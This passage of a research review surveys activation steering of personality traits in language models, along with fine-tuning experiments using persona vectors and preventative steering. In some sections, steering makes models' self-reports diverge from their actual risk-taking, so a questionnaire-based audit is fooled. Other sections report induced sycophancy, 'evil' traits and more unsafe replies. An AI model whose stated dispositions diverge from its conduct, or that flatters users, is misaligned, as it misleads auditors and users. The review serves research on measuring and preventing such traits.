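Frising and Balcells had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Logan Roy, and explain every answer. They turned the explanations into character descriptions. They then had the model answer ten ordinary questions while following each description, and used regression to relate its activations to the characters' Big Five scores.

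The directions worked well for detecting traits, clearly separating adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait even though the regression had used no such adjectives. However, the labels came from the model's own answers, so the directions may reflect how Llama represents traits such as extraversion more than the traits psychologists measure.

To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements about extraversion and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. Half expressed extraversion ("I make friends easily") and half introversion ("I don't talk a lot"). As the steering coefficient rose, the model replaced introverted statements with extraverted ones in uneven steps. In open-ended writing, the steering directions had little effect, and other information in the prompt easily overrode them. Coefficients above 0.4 or below -0.4 turned the replies into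 gibberish.

The effect may be weak partly because Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, whereas Chen and colleagues added theirs throughout the reply. Steering at one token can determine a choice made in the next few tokens, but it affects a long answer only indirectly. The experiment shows that this form of steering is weak in open-ended text, but it doesn't establish that Llama 3.3 70B is hard to steer in general.

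Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found a similar gap between readings and output on a different task. They showed Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 60 items of a Big Five questionnaire and asked which trait each item described. For each trait, they identified the neurons that responded most to its items. They then raised the activations of the neurons for a target trait close to the top of their usual range and lowered the activations of those for a competing trait.

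Harada and Hamada changed 30 per cent of the neurons in a layer or in the whole model. A probe that reads the trait from the model's activations then switched to the target trait in up to about 80 per cent of cases. The trait the model named switched in up to about 50 per cent of cases, and sometimes the model named a third trait instead. Even a very broad intervention therefore gave only partial control of the answer.

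The task tests whether a model knows about traits, not whether it expresses them. A model can recognise that talkativeness belongs to extraversion without being talkative, and it may use different neurons for the two. The study still shows that changing a probe's reading as intended is a poor substitute for checking the model's output.

### Traits that models express, suppress or resist

Most steering studies cover only a few traits, often ones that are easy to recognise in text. Zeng and colleagues examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits fell into four groups: general style and personality, conduct as a clinician, teaching young children, and carrying out tasks as an agent. They raised the steering coefficient from 0 to 2.5 and had gpt-oss-20b score the replies out of 100.

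A trait counts as natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. An intractable trait starts below 70 and gains little, or the researchers cannot find a usable steering direction for it.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

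The last figure includes the trait evil, for which the standard extraction failed. All nine agent traits, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering had the largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models normally suppress.

A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. All six traits that were natural in both models were among the desirable ones, and none of the undesirable traits was natural in either model. Zeng and colleagues infer that a model's default traits follow the norms of its training and that steering mainly brings out departures from them. The match is striking, but it relies on one psychologist and on a judge model that was also one of the models under test.

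The categories are a weaker guide to how firmly a model holds a trait. A trait that starts at 90 cannot gain more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, so it will count as natural however easy it is to steer. Zeng and colleagues used only positive coefficients, so they did not test whether steering could remove these defaults. In *PERSONA*, a negative coefficient lowered dependability in Qwen2.5-7B from 93.5 to 68.9. The gains are also averages over several layers, so a trait that rose 30 points at one layer and not at all at four others would have an average gain of only 6 points and could count as intractable.

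The researchers then steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, covering all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits interfered with each other, and both scores fell more than 20 points below what each direction achieved alone. This never happened when one of the traits was a default, which is unsurprising because default traits score well without steering. The drops matter more to developers, because they show that two directions that work separately may fail together.

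### What strong steering does to the text

Stronger steering usually raises a trait score only up to a point. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with sparse autoencoder features and found diminishing returns for all five traits. Beyond a certain strength, replies start to become disjointed or stop making sense.

Izawa and colleagues found that this failure comes sooner when steering amplifies a persona than when it suppresses one. This held for all six of their personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that an extreme persona takes the model further from the text it normally produces.

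Standard benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's replies. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores stayed within 0.5 per cent of normal for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that had already ruined the models' ordinary replies. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which leaves little room for incoherence. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell modestly and only after the text had begun to deteriorate.

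Perplexity was also a poor guide. Researchers calculate it by having the unsteered model reread the text and assign a probability to each token:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Low perplexity means that the text was predictable, so a reply that keeps repeating the same phrase can have low perplexity and still be useless. The personality-sliders study reports higher trait scores than ordinary steering at the same perplexity, but equal perplexity doesn't establish that the two methods produced equally readable text.

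Izawa and colleagues measured coherence by having GPT-4.1-mini score each reply for clarity, confusion and made-up information. This comes closer to what a reader would notice, but it mixes readability with accuracy. A clear reply full of invented facts would score lower, so a model steered toward the hallucination persona cannot express it without lowering its coherence score.

Other claims that steering is harmless are partly a result of how researchers chose its strength. Bhandari and colleagues raised the coefficient as far as they could while keeping the average fluency score at 3.5 out of 5 or above. This is a sensible way to choose a setting, but it made acceptable fluency a requirement of the experiment as well as a result. In *PERSONA*, a version of steering that chooses its own coefficients for each message left MMLU scores almost unchanged. It chose coefficients near zero on those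 questions, so the test provides little evidence about how a model performs under strong steering.

*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that steering towards low openness may make a model refuse to interact, which is unhelpful even if the reply is readable. A judge could still count the refusal as a convincing display of the trait. Steering also affected safety in *PERSONA*. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 25.3 per cent of harmful prompts without steering, 29.8 per cent when steered towards the inventive end of openness and 20.5 per cent when steered towards the opposite end.

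#### Choosing where to steer

Choosing the layer more carefully is one way to limit the damage. Bhandari and colleagues slightly shifted each layer's activations on neutral prompts and selected the layer where this most changed the next-token probabilities. For every new prompt, they also found the layer that responded most to that prompt and gave it 20 per cent of the weight. The most responsive layer may not be the best one to steer, because a large change in next-token probabilities may have little to do with the trait.

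In March 2026, Izawa and colleagues proposed steering only the three attention heads they had linked to all six personas. They argue that adding a direction to the whole residual stream also amplifies unrelated material. They compared the two methods by plotting trait scores against coherence at many steering strengths, and report that steering the heads preserved more coherence at the same trait score.

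Izawa and colleagues' comparison is more informative than a single pair of scores because any method can look coherent if the steering is weak enough. They tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on six vivid personas. They found that the components they call "style modulation heads" mainly affect style and have little effect on factual content. Changing these components may therefore be a good way to alter how a model sounds, but less useful for altering what it decides.

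### What reliable steering would require

A single high trait score is weak evidence that steering controls the trait. A reliable direction should move the trait both up and down, and researchers can only test this with questions on which the unsteered model scores near the middle. Dependability in Qwen2.5-7B starts at 93.5, so it has little room to rise. The Jungian scores have a similar problem, and a drop in them could also come from steering disrupting the model's answers.

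The effect should also grow predictably with the coefficient, and a high correlation between the two does not guarantee this. In *PERSONA*, the nervousness score rose by 6, 33 and 51 points over three equal increases in the coefficient, yet the four scores correlate with the coefficient at 0.95. The first increase was a poor guide to the second, so studies need to report the score at every coefficient tested.

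Steering should be tested on prompts that differ in more than wording from those used to find the direction. Feng and colleagues tested on held-out questions, but the same language model had written both sets. Frising and Balcells ran a harder test, in which the model wrote open-ended text instead of choosing statements, and most of the effect disappeared. A good test would also include prompts that already describe a different personality, since developers often combine steering with a system prompt.

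Researchers should report coherence at each steering strength, using the same replies that they score for the trait. They should also compare steering with a well-written persona prompt at equal coherence, and with random directions of the same length.

Finally, steering experiments should also score the traits they don't target. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* changed one trait at a time without measuring the other four, and recommends a five-trait benchmark for future work. The choice of traits to score also matters. In *PERSONA*, steering along the outgoing direction with a coefficient of 1 raised the outgoing score from 45.4 to 85.0 and left agreeableness almost unchanged, at 91.0 compared with 90.8. Measuring carelessness would be a more demanding check, because its direction overlaps much more with the outgoing direction.

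## Steering experiments scored on behaviour in tasks

A steered model can sound more organised or more daring and still make the same decisions. To find out whether its decisions change, researchers have to compare its choices with and without steering. Three groups did this in the second half of 2026. Liu and colleagues found large changes in the choices of seven models, and Zhang and colleagues found smaller changes in one model. Kocielnik and colleagues found that steering with directions built from descriptions of risk-takers changed how four models described themselves but not how they gambled.

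### Steering choices in everyday scenarios

Liu and colleagues built their directions from different scenarios than the ones they used to test choices. For each scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two opposite actions and a reason for preferring each. For Organisation, one reason was a liking for loose, mixed-up arrangements and the other was a liking for putting everything in its place. The researchers ran the reasons through the model they wanted to steer, averaged the activations for each side over 40 pairs, and subtracted the second mean from the first. The resulting direction should push the model towards option A, which is always the looser, riskier or less honest choice.

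They then searched every layer for the steering coefficients that moved choices most. They accepted a setting only if fewer than 1 per cent of replies lacked a readable choice and no more than 5 per cent got stuck in repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 8 of 32, with coefficients of −2 and +3. The same directions had much less effect after layer 14. The search used some of the held-out scenarios, so the final figures for first-person choices may be slightly inflated.

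The steering was fairly strong. Across the seven models, the positive coefficient moved activations by 2.1 to 4.1 times the average difference between the two kinds of reason. The table shows how often each model then chose option A, averaged over 20 behavioural patterns and four settings. The last two columns give the swing (the percentage-point difference between positive and negative steering) for two of the settings.

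| Model | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering | Swing, choosing for itself | Swing, carrying out a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 26.3% | 85.2% | 77.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.5% | 23.0% | 75.7% | 73.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 19.9% | 87.1% | 81.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.7% | 16.8% | 87.4% | 88.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.1% | 23.7% | 86.2% | 86.5 | 73.9 |
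| Gemma-2-2B | 12.5% | 19.8% | 74.2% | 62.1 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.7% | 19.5% | 83.2% | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| Average | 9.6% | 21.3% | 82.7% | 79.6 | 67.4 |

Steering could make the models choose option A more or less often, but most of the change was an increase because they seldom chose it without steering. All the steering directions came from first-person scenarios, yet they also changed the advice the models gave (by 71.6 points on everyday matters and 73.8 on tasks) and how they proposed to carry out tasks. This is strong evidence that one internal change can shift the same kind of choice in several settings. It is also compatible with the earlier finding that unsteered profiles differ between settings, because the same change can be applied to different baselines.

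The 67.4-point swing on tasks was in announced plans, which Llama-3.1-8B did not follow when it sorted the meeting notes. The finished work may therefore have changed by less.

The test also resembled the material used to find the directions. The options included statements of preference, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from the same descriptions it had used to write the reasons. The situations were new to the steered model, but it could have favoured an option because its wording resembled those reasons. Options that described only the actions would have made a harder test.

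### Whether each direction controls its own pattern

If the Organisation direction controls organisation specifically, it should have little effect on a choice about obedience. Liu and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.1-8B by steering with each pattern's direction and testing choices on three other patterns, ranging from the most similar to the least similar.

| Direction used | Average swing in choices |
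|---|---|
| The pattern's own direction | 77.9 points |
| Most similar other direction (average cosine 0.48) | 63.0 |
| Direction of middling similarity (0.14) | 28.0 |
| Least similar other direction (0.01) | 42.8 |
| Random direction of the same length | 9.1 |

Reassuringly, an equally large push in a random direction didn't usually change the choice. But the researchers estimate that directions for unrelated patterns had an effect equal to about a third of the scale, so some of what looks like control over organisation is a more general effect.

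One explanation is that many of the directions make a model less restrained, and option A is always the less restrained choice. Another is that they make it favour the letter A or the first option. In eight of the 60 combinations, the two directions were at least slightly opposed, so steering with one might have been expected to reduce the other's option A choices. The effect reversed in only two of these eight. Repeating the experiment with the options swapped would help to separate the two explanations.

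Liu and colleagues prefer to explain the overlap by saying that the models made the same choices for different reasons. In one scenario, Llama had to decide whether to gather its scattered recipes in one place. Steering along the Organisation direction made it leave them scattered because a single collection "would be too structured". Steering along the Sensation Seeking direction, which was almost perpendicular, led to the same choice, but the model described the search as an adventure and itself as a "culinary thrill-seeker". Different motives can lead to the same act, which would explain some of the overlap. It also means that counting choices isn't enough to tell which tendency the steering changed.

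Steering can also change the model's reasons without changing its choice. In another scenario, friends on holiday had agreed to visit museums, but the model was in the mood for cafés. Without steering, Llama chose the cafés and said it was tired. Steering with the direction for Positive Urgency, the tendency to act rashly when excited, did not change that choice, but the model now talked about "raw, unbridled energy" and following its heart. A judge that read the reply would detect a large change in personality that the program counting choices would not record.

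### The intended choice with a different disposition

This separation between choice and reason led Liu and colleagues to compare two ways of building a direction. The first, described above, averages activations over the reasons. The second averages them over the actions, which is closer to the usual method of averaging over a model's replies. Both use the same scenarios, but the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, meaning that about 14 per cent of the squared length of one lies along the other.

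In Llama-3.1-8B, both Organisation directions made the model leave six bags of groceries unpacked. With the direction derived from reasons, it said this felt "more spontaneous and flexible". With the direction derived from actions, it said it was "not really in the mood to unpack everything right now". The second reply contains the intended choice but expresses laziness rather than a liking for improvisation, an off-target shift that the paper calls trait drift.

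The stated choice can also hide such a shift. In a scenario about sincerity, a student needs a recommendation letter from a professor who has written a weak paper. The direction from reasons made Llama flatter the professor to get the letter, as intended. With the direction from actions, Llama said it would give honest feedback but then called the professor a genius. The program would count that reply as the sincere option.

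These examples show a problem with measuring steering by choices alone. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with five patterns but give no rate, so it is unclear how much more often directions from actions cause it. A sparse autoencoder gave some supporting evidence. The direction from reasons aligned with a feature that responds to improvisation, while the direction from actions aligned with one that responds to phrases such as "I don't care".

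Directions from reasons can have this problem too. When Liu and colleagues used one to make Llama leave thirty spice jars in a jumble, the model wrote that "it's easier to just grab what I need" and that it didn't mind the clutter, which sounds at least partly like saving effort. The comparison also favours directions from reasons, because the researchers judged the replies by the reasons given in them. A direction derived from statements about liking spontaneity should be good at producing more such statements. It may still be the better choice for a developer who wants a consistent character, but the model's fluent explanations aren't evidence that the stated motive caused the choice.

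### One feature for each trait

Zhang and colleagues looked for just one sparse autoencoder feature to steer each Big Five trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They then tested whether steering with that feature changed the model's choices in situations that other researchers had written.

To find candidate features, the researchers used 500 pairs of reactions for each trait. Both reactions in a pair began with the same situation, such as comforting someone after a break-up, but one speaker offered warm support while the other concentrated on practical realities. The researchers counted how many reactions of each kind activated each feature. They kept a feature if the two counts differed by at least 80 and it was active in at least 20 per cent of the reactions of one kind.

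A feature that responds to a trait may not affect what the model writes. One feature was active in 88.4 per cent of conscientious reactions and 9.6 per cent of careless ones, but steering with it barely changed the text. Zhang and colleagues therefore steered with every candidate feature at several strengths on six questions. A language model judged whether the replies stayed coherent and changed in line with the trait, and a psychologist reviewed its decisions. A feature had to work on only one of the six questions to pass.

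This is a lenient rule. If a judge wrongly accepted 5 per cent of useless results, a useless feature would have about a 26 per cent chance of passing at least one question. In a separate check of 723 candidates, the language model accepted 286 and three psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. The human review is important because the psychologists rejected nearly two-thirds of the features the language model had accepted. The rule also lets many features through, so it doesn't determine which one should represent each trait. If the researchers had picked the most successful ones after seeing the final results, those results would look too good.

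The conscientiousness feature activates mostly on full stops, but it probably responds to something about the preceding sentence. Language models often gather information about a sentence at its end. A full stop was among the feature's strongest triggers in all but one of the 347 conscientious reactions that activated it. Only 31 careless reactions activated it, although they also ended with full stops. The gap was similar after rewording.

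#### Effects on advice

The main test used TRAIT, the benchmark of everyday requests for advice. The model had to write out its reasoning and choose one of four answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that expressed the high end of the trait, first when steering towards the high end and then when steering towards the low end. It also includes results for a persona prompt and for contrastive activation addition, which uses an ordinary difference of means.

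| Trait | No steering | Single feature | Contrastive steering | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | 0.785 / 0.628 | 0.807 / 0.422 | 0.758 / 0.610 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | 0.904 / 0.829 | 0.715 / 0.763 | 0.861 / 0.822 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 / 0.397 | 0.295 / 0.143 | 0.572 / 0.215 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 / 0.102 | 0.929 / 0.127 | 0.221 / 0.126 |
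| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 / 0.516 | 0.614 / 0.352 | 0.616 / 0.403 |

The single features moved all five scores in the intended directions, and at least 94 per cent of the answers remained valid. The effects on extraversion and neuroticism are large enough to be convincing. The openness score rose by 2.2 points and fell by 0.5. If the researchers used all 1,000 situations for the trait, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so both changes could easily be chance.

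Contrastive steering appears to have had a very large effect on neuroticism, but only 14 per cent of the answers were valid when the researchers raised the trait and 28 per cent when they lowered it. In one failed reply, the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck in the situation. The score of 0.929 is based only on the valid answers, and the model could have chosen quite differently in the rest.

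Contrastive steering moved agreeableness and openness much further than the single features did, with at least 93 per cent of answers valid, so this failure does not make it worse in general. It did so even though Zhang and colleagues had tuned it less carefully than their own method, applying it at the layers where they had found their features and at one fixed strength from an earlier paper. The persona prompt also had a wider range than the feature for extraversion and openness. A single feature can shift some traits gently, but no method was best for all five.

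#### Whether the match with people was predicted

Zhang and colleagues applied the same features to SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities, and compared the changes with research on human personality. Steering towards conscientiousness raised accuracy on managing responsibilities from 0.571 to 0.618, and steering away from it lowered accuracy to 0.446. Steering towards neuroticism lowered the score for confidence regulation from 0.520 to 0.408. Both results fit what psychologists know about these traits.

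The paper describes such results as consistent with human findings, but it makes this argument after presenting the scores. It lists no advance predictions and reports no significance tests. With dozens of abilities and a large literature on personality, it is easy to explain most changes. For example, steering towards neuroticism also raised scores for creative skill and social warmth, and the paper suggests that negative emotion may make the model's associations richer. If those scores had fallen, stress would have explained that equally well.

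Some scores are also based on very few questions. The three results for artistic skill under extraversion steering were 0.462, 0.615 and 0.769, which equal 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13. The rise from 0.462 to 0.769 could therefore come from four questions.

There are other reasons to check the results. Steering towards openness reportedly produced a pronounced improvement in creative skill, but the score was 0.633 both with and without steering. For four abilities, including impulse regulation, the scores for the extraversion feature matched those for the neuroticism feature to four decimal places at all three settings. The unsteered scores should match, but identical effects from two unrelated features suggest a copying error.

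In a better test, researchers would use a published table of correlations in people to predict the sign of each change in the model before running the experiment. Until someone does that, the SocialEval results are weak evidence of a human-like pattern. The TRAIT results for extraversion and neuroticism are more persuasive because its researchers specified in advance which answers should become more common.

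### Risk-taking in games and questionnaires

Neither of these studies had the steered models describe themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues made the same change to the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B during a questionnaire and during a game, in separate conversations, and measured the results of both.

The two games were the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the balloon task, a player decides how many times to pump up a balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it bursts. For self-reports, the researchers used the BFI, which doesn't mention risk, and DOSPERT, which asks how likely someone is to do risky things such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on a horse race.

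They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- Task instructions tell the model to take or avoid risks in the particular game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible".
- Own choices use no written description. The researchers sorted different card boards (or balloons) by how far the model itself was inclined to go, then compared its activations at the two extremes.
- Risk descriptions portray a risk-taking person without mentioning the games, for example as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure".
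- Big Five profiles describe someone who is open and outgoing and low on the other three traits, without mentioning risk.

The researchers steered with each direction positively and negatively and took the difference between the two scores. To decide whether the difference was large, they compared it with the effects of eight random directions in the same model:

standardised swing = swing from the direction / standard deviation of swings from random directions

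An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average. Each test in the table combines one method, one model and one game or questionnaire.

| Source of the direction | Games: tests passed | Games: median swing | Self-report: tests passed | Self-report: median swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the BFI |
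| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |

Steering with directions derived from descriptions of a risk-taker made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but had no detectable effect on their play. The games did respond to steering, because directions derived from the models' own choices changed play in every test. At strengths from half to eight times the usual one, the description-based directions still affected play no more than random directions did.

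Directions derived from a model's own choices show the opposite gap, but they don't capture a general taste for risk. A direction derived from one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other. One reason could be that the boards on which a model turns over many cards are likely to be favourable. The direction may then partly represent "this board is safe", which would make the model turn over more cards without making it bolder. Such a direction would have little effect in the balloon game or on a questionnaire.

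The results of the two games alone are therefore reason to doubt that these models have a single internal setting for risk-taking. Human risk-taking is also only partly general, but no direction in this study had an effect on games and questionnaires comparable to the general factor in people.

#### Removing the obvious cues

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, because they changed both play and self-reports. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible contains the idea of a large quantity as well as risk, so steering with it might just make large numbers more likely.

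Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more directions for such cues, covering task wording, quantities, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items. They then subtracted from each steering direction whatever it shared with these twelve. If steering then had little effect, the original effect must have come mostly from the cues.

After this subtraction, the directions from task instructions kept 32 per cent of their effect on play (95 per cent confidence interval 18 to 47). Quantity cues accounted for most of the loss, and the remaining effect no longer passed the test at any steering strength. Directions from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect on play. For the three groups of directions that affected self-reports, that effect fell to about 65 per cent of its original size.

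This is good evidence that task instructions changed play and self-reports partly for different reasons, but it doesn't prove that the 68 per cent they lost was irrelevant to risk. Taking more risk in the card game means choosing a larger number, so removing the idea of a large quantity also removes part of what the instruction asked for, as the researchers acknowledge. A game in which the riskier choice is the smaller number would separate risk from quantity more cleanly.

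The directions that changed play were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-reports, and subtracting one kind from the other left the latter with at least 92 per cent of its effect. This fits the idea of two separate representations, but perpendicular directions can still rely on the same later processing. Much more of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed related directions from the activations at every layer, not just from the added vector. Own-choice directions, for example, kept only 40 per cent of their effect on play.

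#### Saying one thing and doing another

Because the two kinds of direction overlap so little, a researcher can combine them to control play and self-report together. Kocielnik and colleagues used a weighted sum:

combined direction = (1 − β) × behaviour direction ± β × self-report direction

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and they scaled the combined direction to length one. Suppose the behaviour direction is (1, 0), the self-report direction is (0, 1) and β is 0.5. With a plus sign, the combined direction is about (0.71, 0.71), which should make the model play more boldly and describe itself as bolder. With a minus sign, it is about (0.71, −0.71), which should make the model play more boldly but describe itself as more cautious.

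With the plus sign, play and self-report moved in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 69 to 89 per cent across the four models. The researchers could make a model overstate or understate its appetite for risk.

These percentages count the direction of each change, not its size, so they don't mean that the models became reckless while claiming to be timid. Some resistance also remained in Ministral, where the minus sign produced its intended result 29 percentage points less often than the plus sign. Qwen showed no difference. Resistance was greater when the behaviour direction alone also shifted the self-report the same way. Play and self-report are therefore connected in these models, but usually too weakly to keep them consistent with each other.

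The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can change without a matching change in how it describes itself. An auditor who used only the questionnaire could conclude that a model had become more cautious when its play had become riskier. Producing this mismatch requires access to the model's activations, and the experiment doesn't show that it arises on its own.

### Economic games and emotions

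*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered language models with directions for traits such as altruism while the models played economic games. Steering changed both their moves and the justifications they gave, but the two could diverge here too. A model might talk more generously without a matching change in its strategy. This adds to the card game result because altruism is easier to express in words than a preference for a certain number of cards, yet the models' words were still an imperfect guide to their play.

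Most of this work uses small or mid-sized open-weight models. An important exception is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports that the model has internal directions for emotion concepts, and that steering with them can change its preferences and how often it misbehaves in test scenarios. Emotions are usually passing states, so the study is not direct evidence of stable traits. However, it is evidence against any simple rule that steering can change behaviour in a task only if the direction was derived from that task.

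### Whether the results conflict

Liu and colleagues appear to have succeeded where Kocielnik and colleagues failed. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both also compared their steering directions with random ones, so the successful result isn't just the effect of making a large change to the activations.

Liu and colleagues derived their directions from reasons for acting in a certain way in a concrete situation, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues derived their descriptive directions from portraits of a kind of person. A reason such as "I like rummaging for what I need" is more closely tied to an act than a phrase such as "seeks thrills and adventure", which doesn't specify what the person would do with 32 cards.

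The tests differed at least as much. In the card game, the model only had to produce a number, whereas Liu and colleagues' written options partly resembled questionnaire items. If we therefore group the scenarios with self-reports, the studies largely agree that steering along directions derived from verbal accounts of a disposition changes which verbal accounts a model endorses.

This interpretation goes a little too far, because the options also describe acts that matter to users. A model that advises someone to shop without a list has given different advice, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues' results support this objection, since their features came from first-person reactions but still changed advice on a benchmark built by other researchers. Their effects were smaller, with a gap of 3 to 34 points between the two ends, depending on the trait. This may be partly because their source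 material differed more from the test, but they also used single features and a different scale of steering strength.

Across these experiments, steering worked best when the test resembled the material used to derive the steering direction. Directions derived from card boards changed play in the card task but had little effect in the balloon task, and directions derived from trait descriptions changed questionnaire answers. Directions derived from first-person reasons changed choices in four settings, but all four presented the options in the same form. The emotion study may be an exception, so resemblance is probably not the only factor.

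Researchers could test this by combining materials from the two larger studies. Liu and colleagues have directions for five kinds of risk-taking, from financial to social. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarities between these directions range from 0.44 to 0.87, and they are the closest these studies come to a general direction for risk. Adding them during the card game, the balloon game and the two questionnaires would show whether they affect more than the choice between written options. If all four results changed together, and still did so after the researchers removed quantity cues, this would be the best evidence so far of a single risk-taking trait inside a model.

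## Training experiments: how fine-tuning moves traits and their directions

In a steering experiment, researchers choose a direction and test its effect on the model. Fine-tuning is a separate test because nobody has to choose a direction. A developer supplies examples, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make those examples more likely. If a trait direction corresponds to something real in the model, fine-tuning that changes the model's character should also move its activations along that direction. If the activations haven't moved, the direction may affect the model only when a researcher adds it. Questionnaires alone can't measure this movement. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning made self-reports steadier, but they compared only the models' answers.

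### Movement along a direction nobody targeted

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets they had built to make the models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. One dataset consisted of mathematics problems with wrong answers, and training on it surprisingly made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to hallucinate.

The researchers measured how far training had moved the activations along each trait direction u:

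shift = (mean activation after training − mean activation before) · u

Across the datasets, these shifts correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models showed after training, whether or not the dataset was meant to teach it. The researchers derived the directions by prompting the models before this training, so the directions were not fitted to the result.

The correlation is good evidence that the directions track changes in character, but it doesn't show that training caused those changes by moving activations along the directions. The movement could be a side effect, like the shifts in Ghosh's truth probes. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by interfering with the movement during training.

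### Screening training data

A developer would prefer to find harmful examples before training on them. Chen and colleagues compared each reply in the training data with the reply the model would have written to the same question:

projection difference = projection of the training reply − projection of the model's own reply

If a training reply has a projection of 4 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply has a projection of 1, the difference is 3, and training on that example should make the model more sycophantic. Subtracting the model's own projection matters because some questions invite flattery, and training on a flattering reply changes the model little if the model would have flattered the user anyway.

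The researchers tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. They trained models on the examples with the highest differences, those with the lowest, and a random selection. Training on the high group made the traits stronger than training on the random group did, and training on the low group usually made them weaker. This pattern remained after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Projection can therefore find some risky examples that a judge reading the text would miss, which is probably its most practical use.

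### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of keeping an unwanted trait out of a fine-tuned model. The first let the model acquire the trait, then subtracted the trait's direction from its activations whenever the model was in use. The second, which they call preventative steering, added the direction during training and stopped adding it afterwards. Adding an "evil" direction while training on harmful data can work because it supplies the shift that training would otherwise build into the model's weights.

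Suppose a model's own projection on the evil direction is 2, and the training replies are most likely when the projection is 5. Ordinary training raises the projection towards 5 because this makes the replies more likely. The increase is stored in the weights, so it remains after training.

Now suppose the researchers add 3 units of the evil direction throughout training. The total projection is already 2 + 3 = 5, so changing the weights to make the model more evil would no longer make the replies more likely. Training can still change the weights in other ways, for instance to learn the particular answers in the data. When the researchers stop adding the 3 units, the projection returns to 2. In general, if the replies are most likely at a projection of t and the researchers add α units, training moves the model's own projection towards:

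t − α

This account is simplified, since a real trait need not depend on a single number, but it leads to a prediction about harmless data. If the replies are most likely at the model's normal projection of 2, adding 3 units should push the model's own projection down towards −1. Chen's team later found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on correct medical answers did not make the model sycophantic or prone to hallucination. When the researchers added the directions for those two traits during training, both trait scores fell from their ordinary levels to about zero.

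Steering after training also reversed the unwanted changes, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Subtracting a direction from a finished model's activations changes them on every question, including questions unrelated to the trait. Preventative steering had little or no effect on MMLU scores.

The follow-up experiments measured how much each method interfered with learning useful training data. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6 to 93 per cent, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination direction after training returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent. Preventative steering, which adds the direction during training, was clearly better here. It had the same effect on hallucination and left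 accuracy at 79 per cent, though this was still lower than without steering.

#### A less successful replication

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got weaker results with the same kind of direction. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the trained models' trait scores were between 89 and 100 per cent. At the highest steering coefficient, sycophancy scores were still 60 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, 28 per cent in Llama and 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination scores were at least 70 per cent in all three.

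The number of layers steered may explain much of the difference. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen's team steered every layer in the follow-up experiments. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that steering every layer had a much larger effect, although they steered models that had already been trained.

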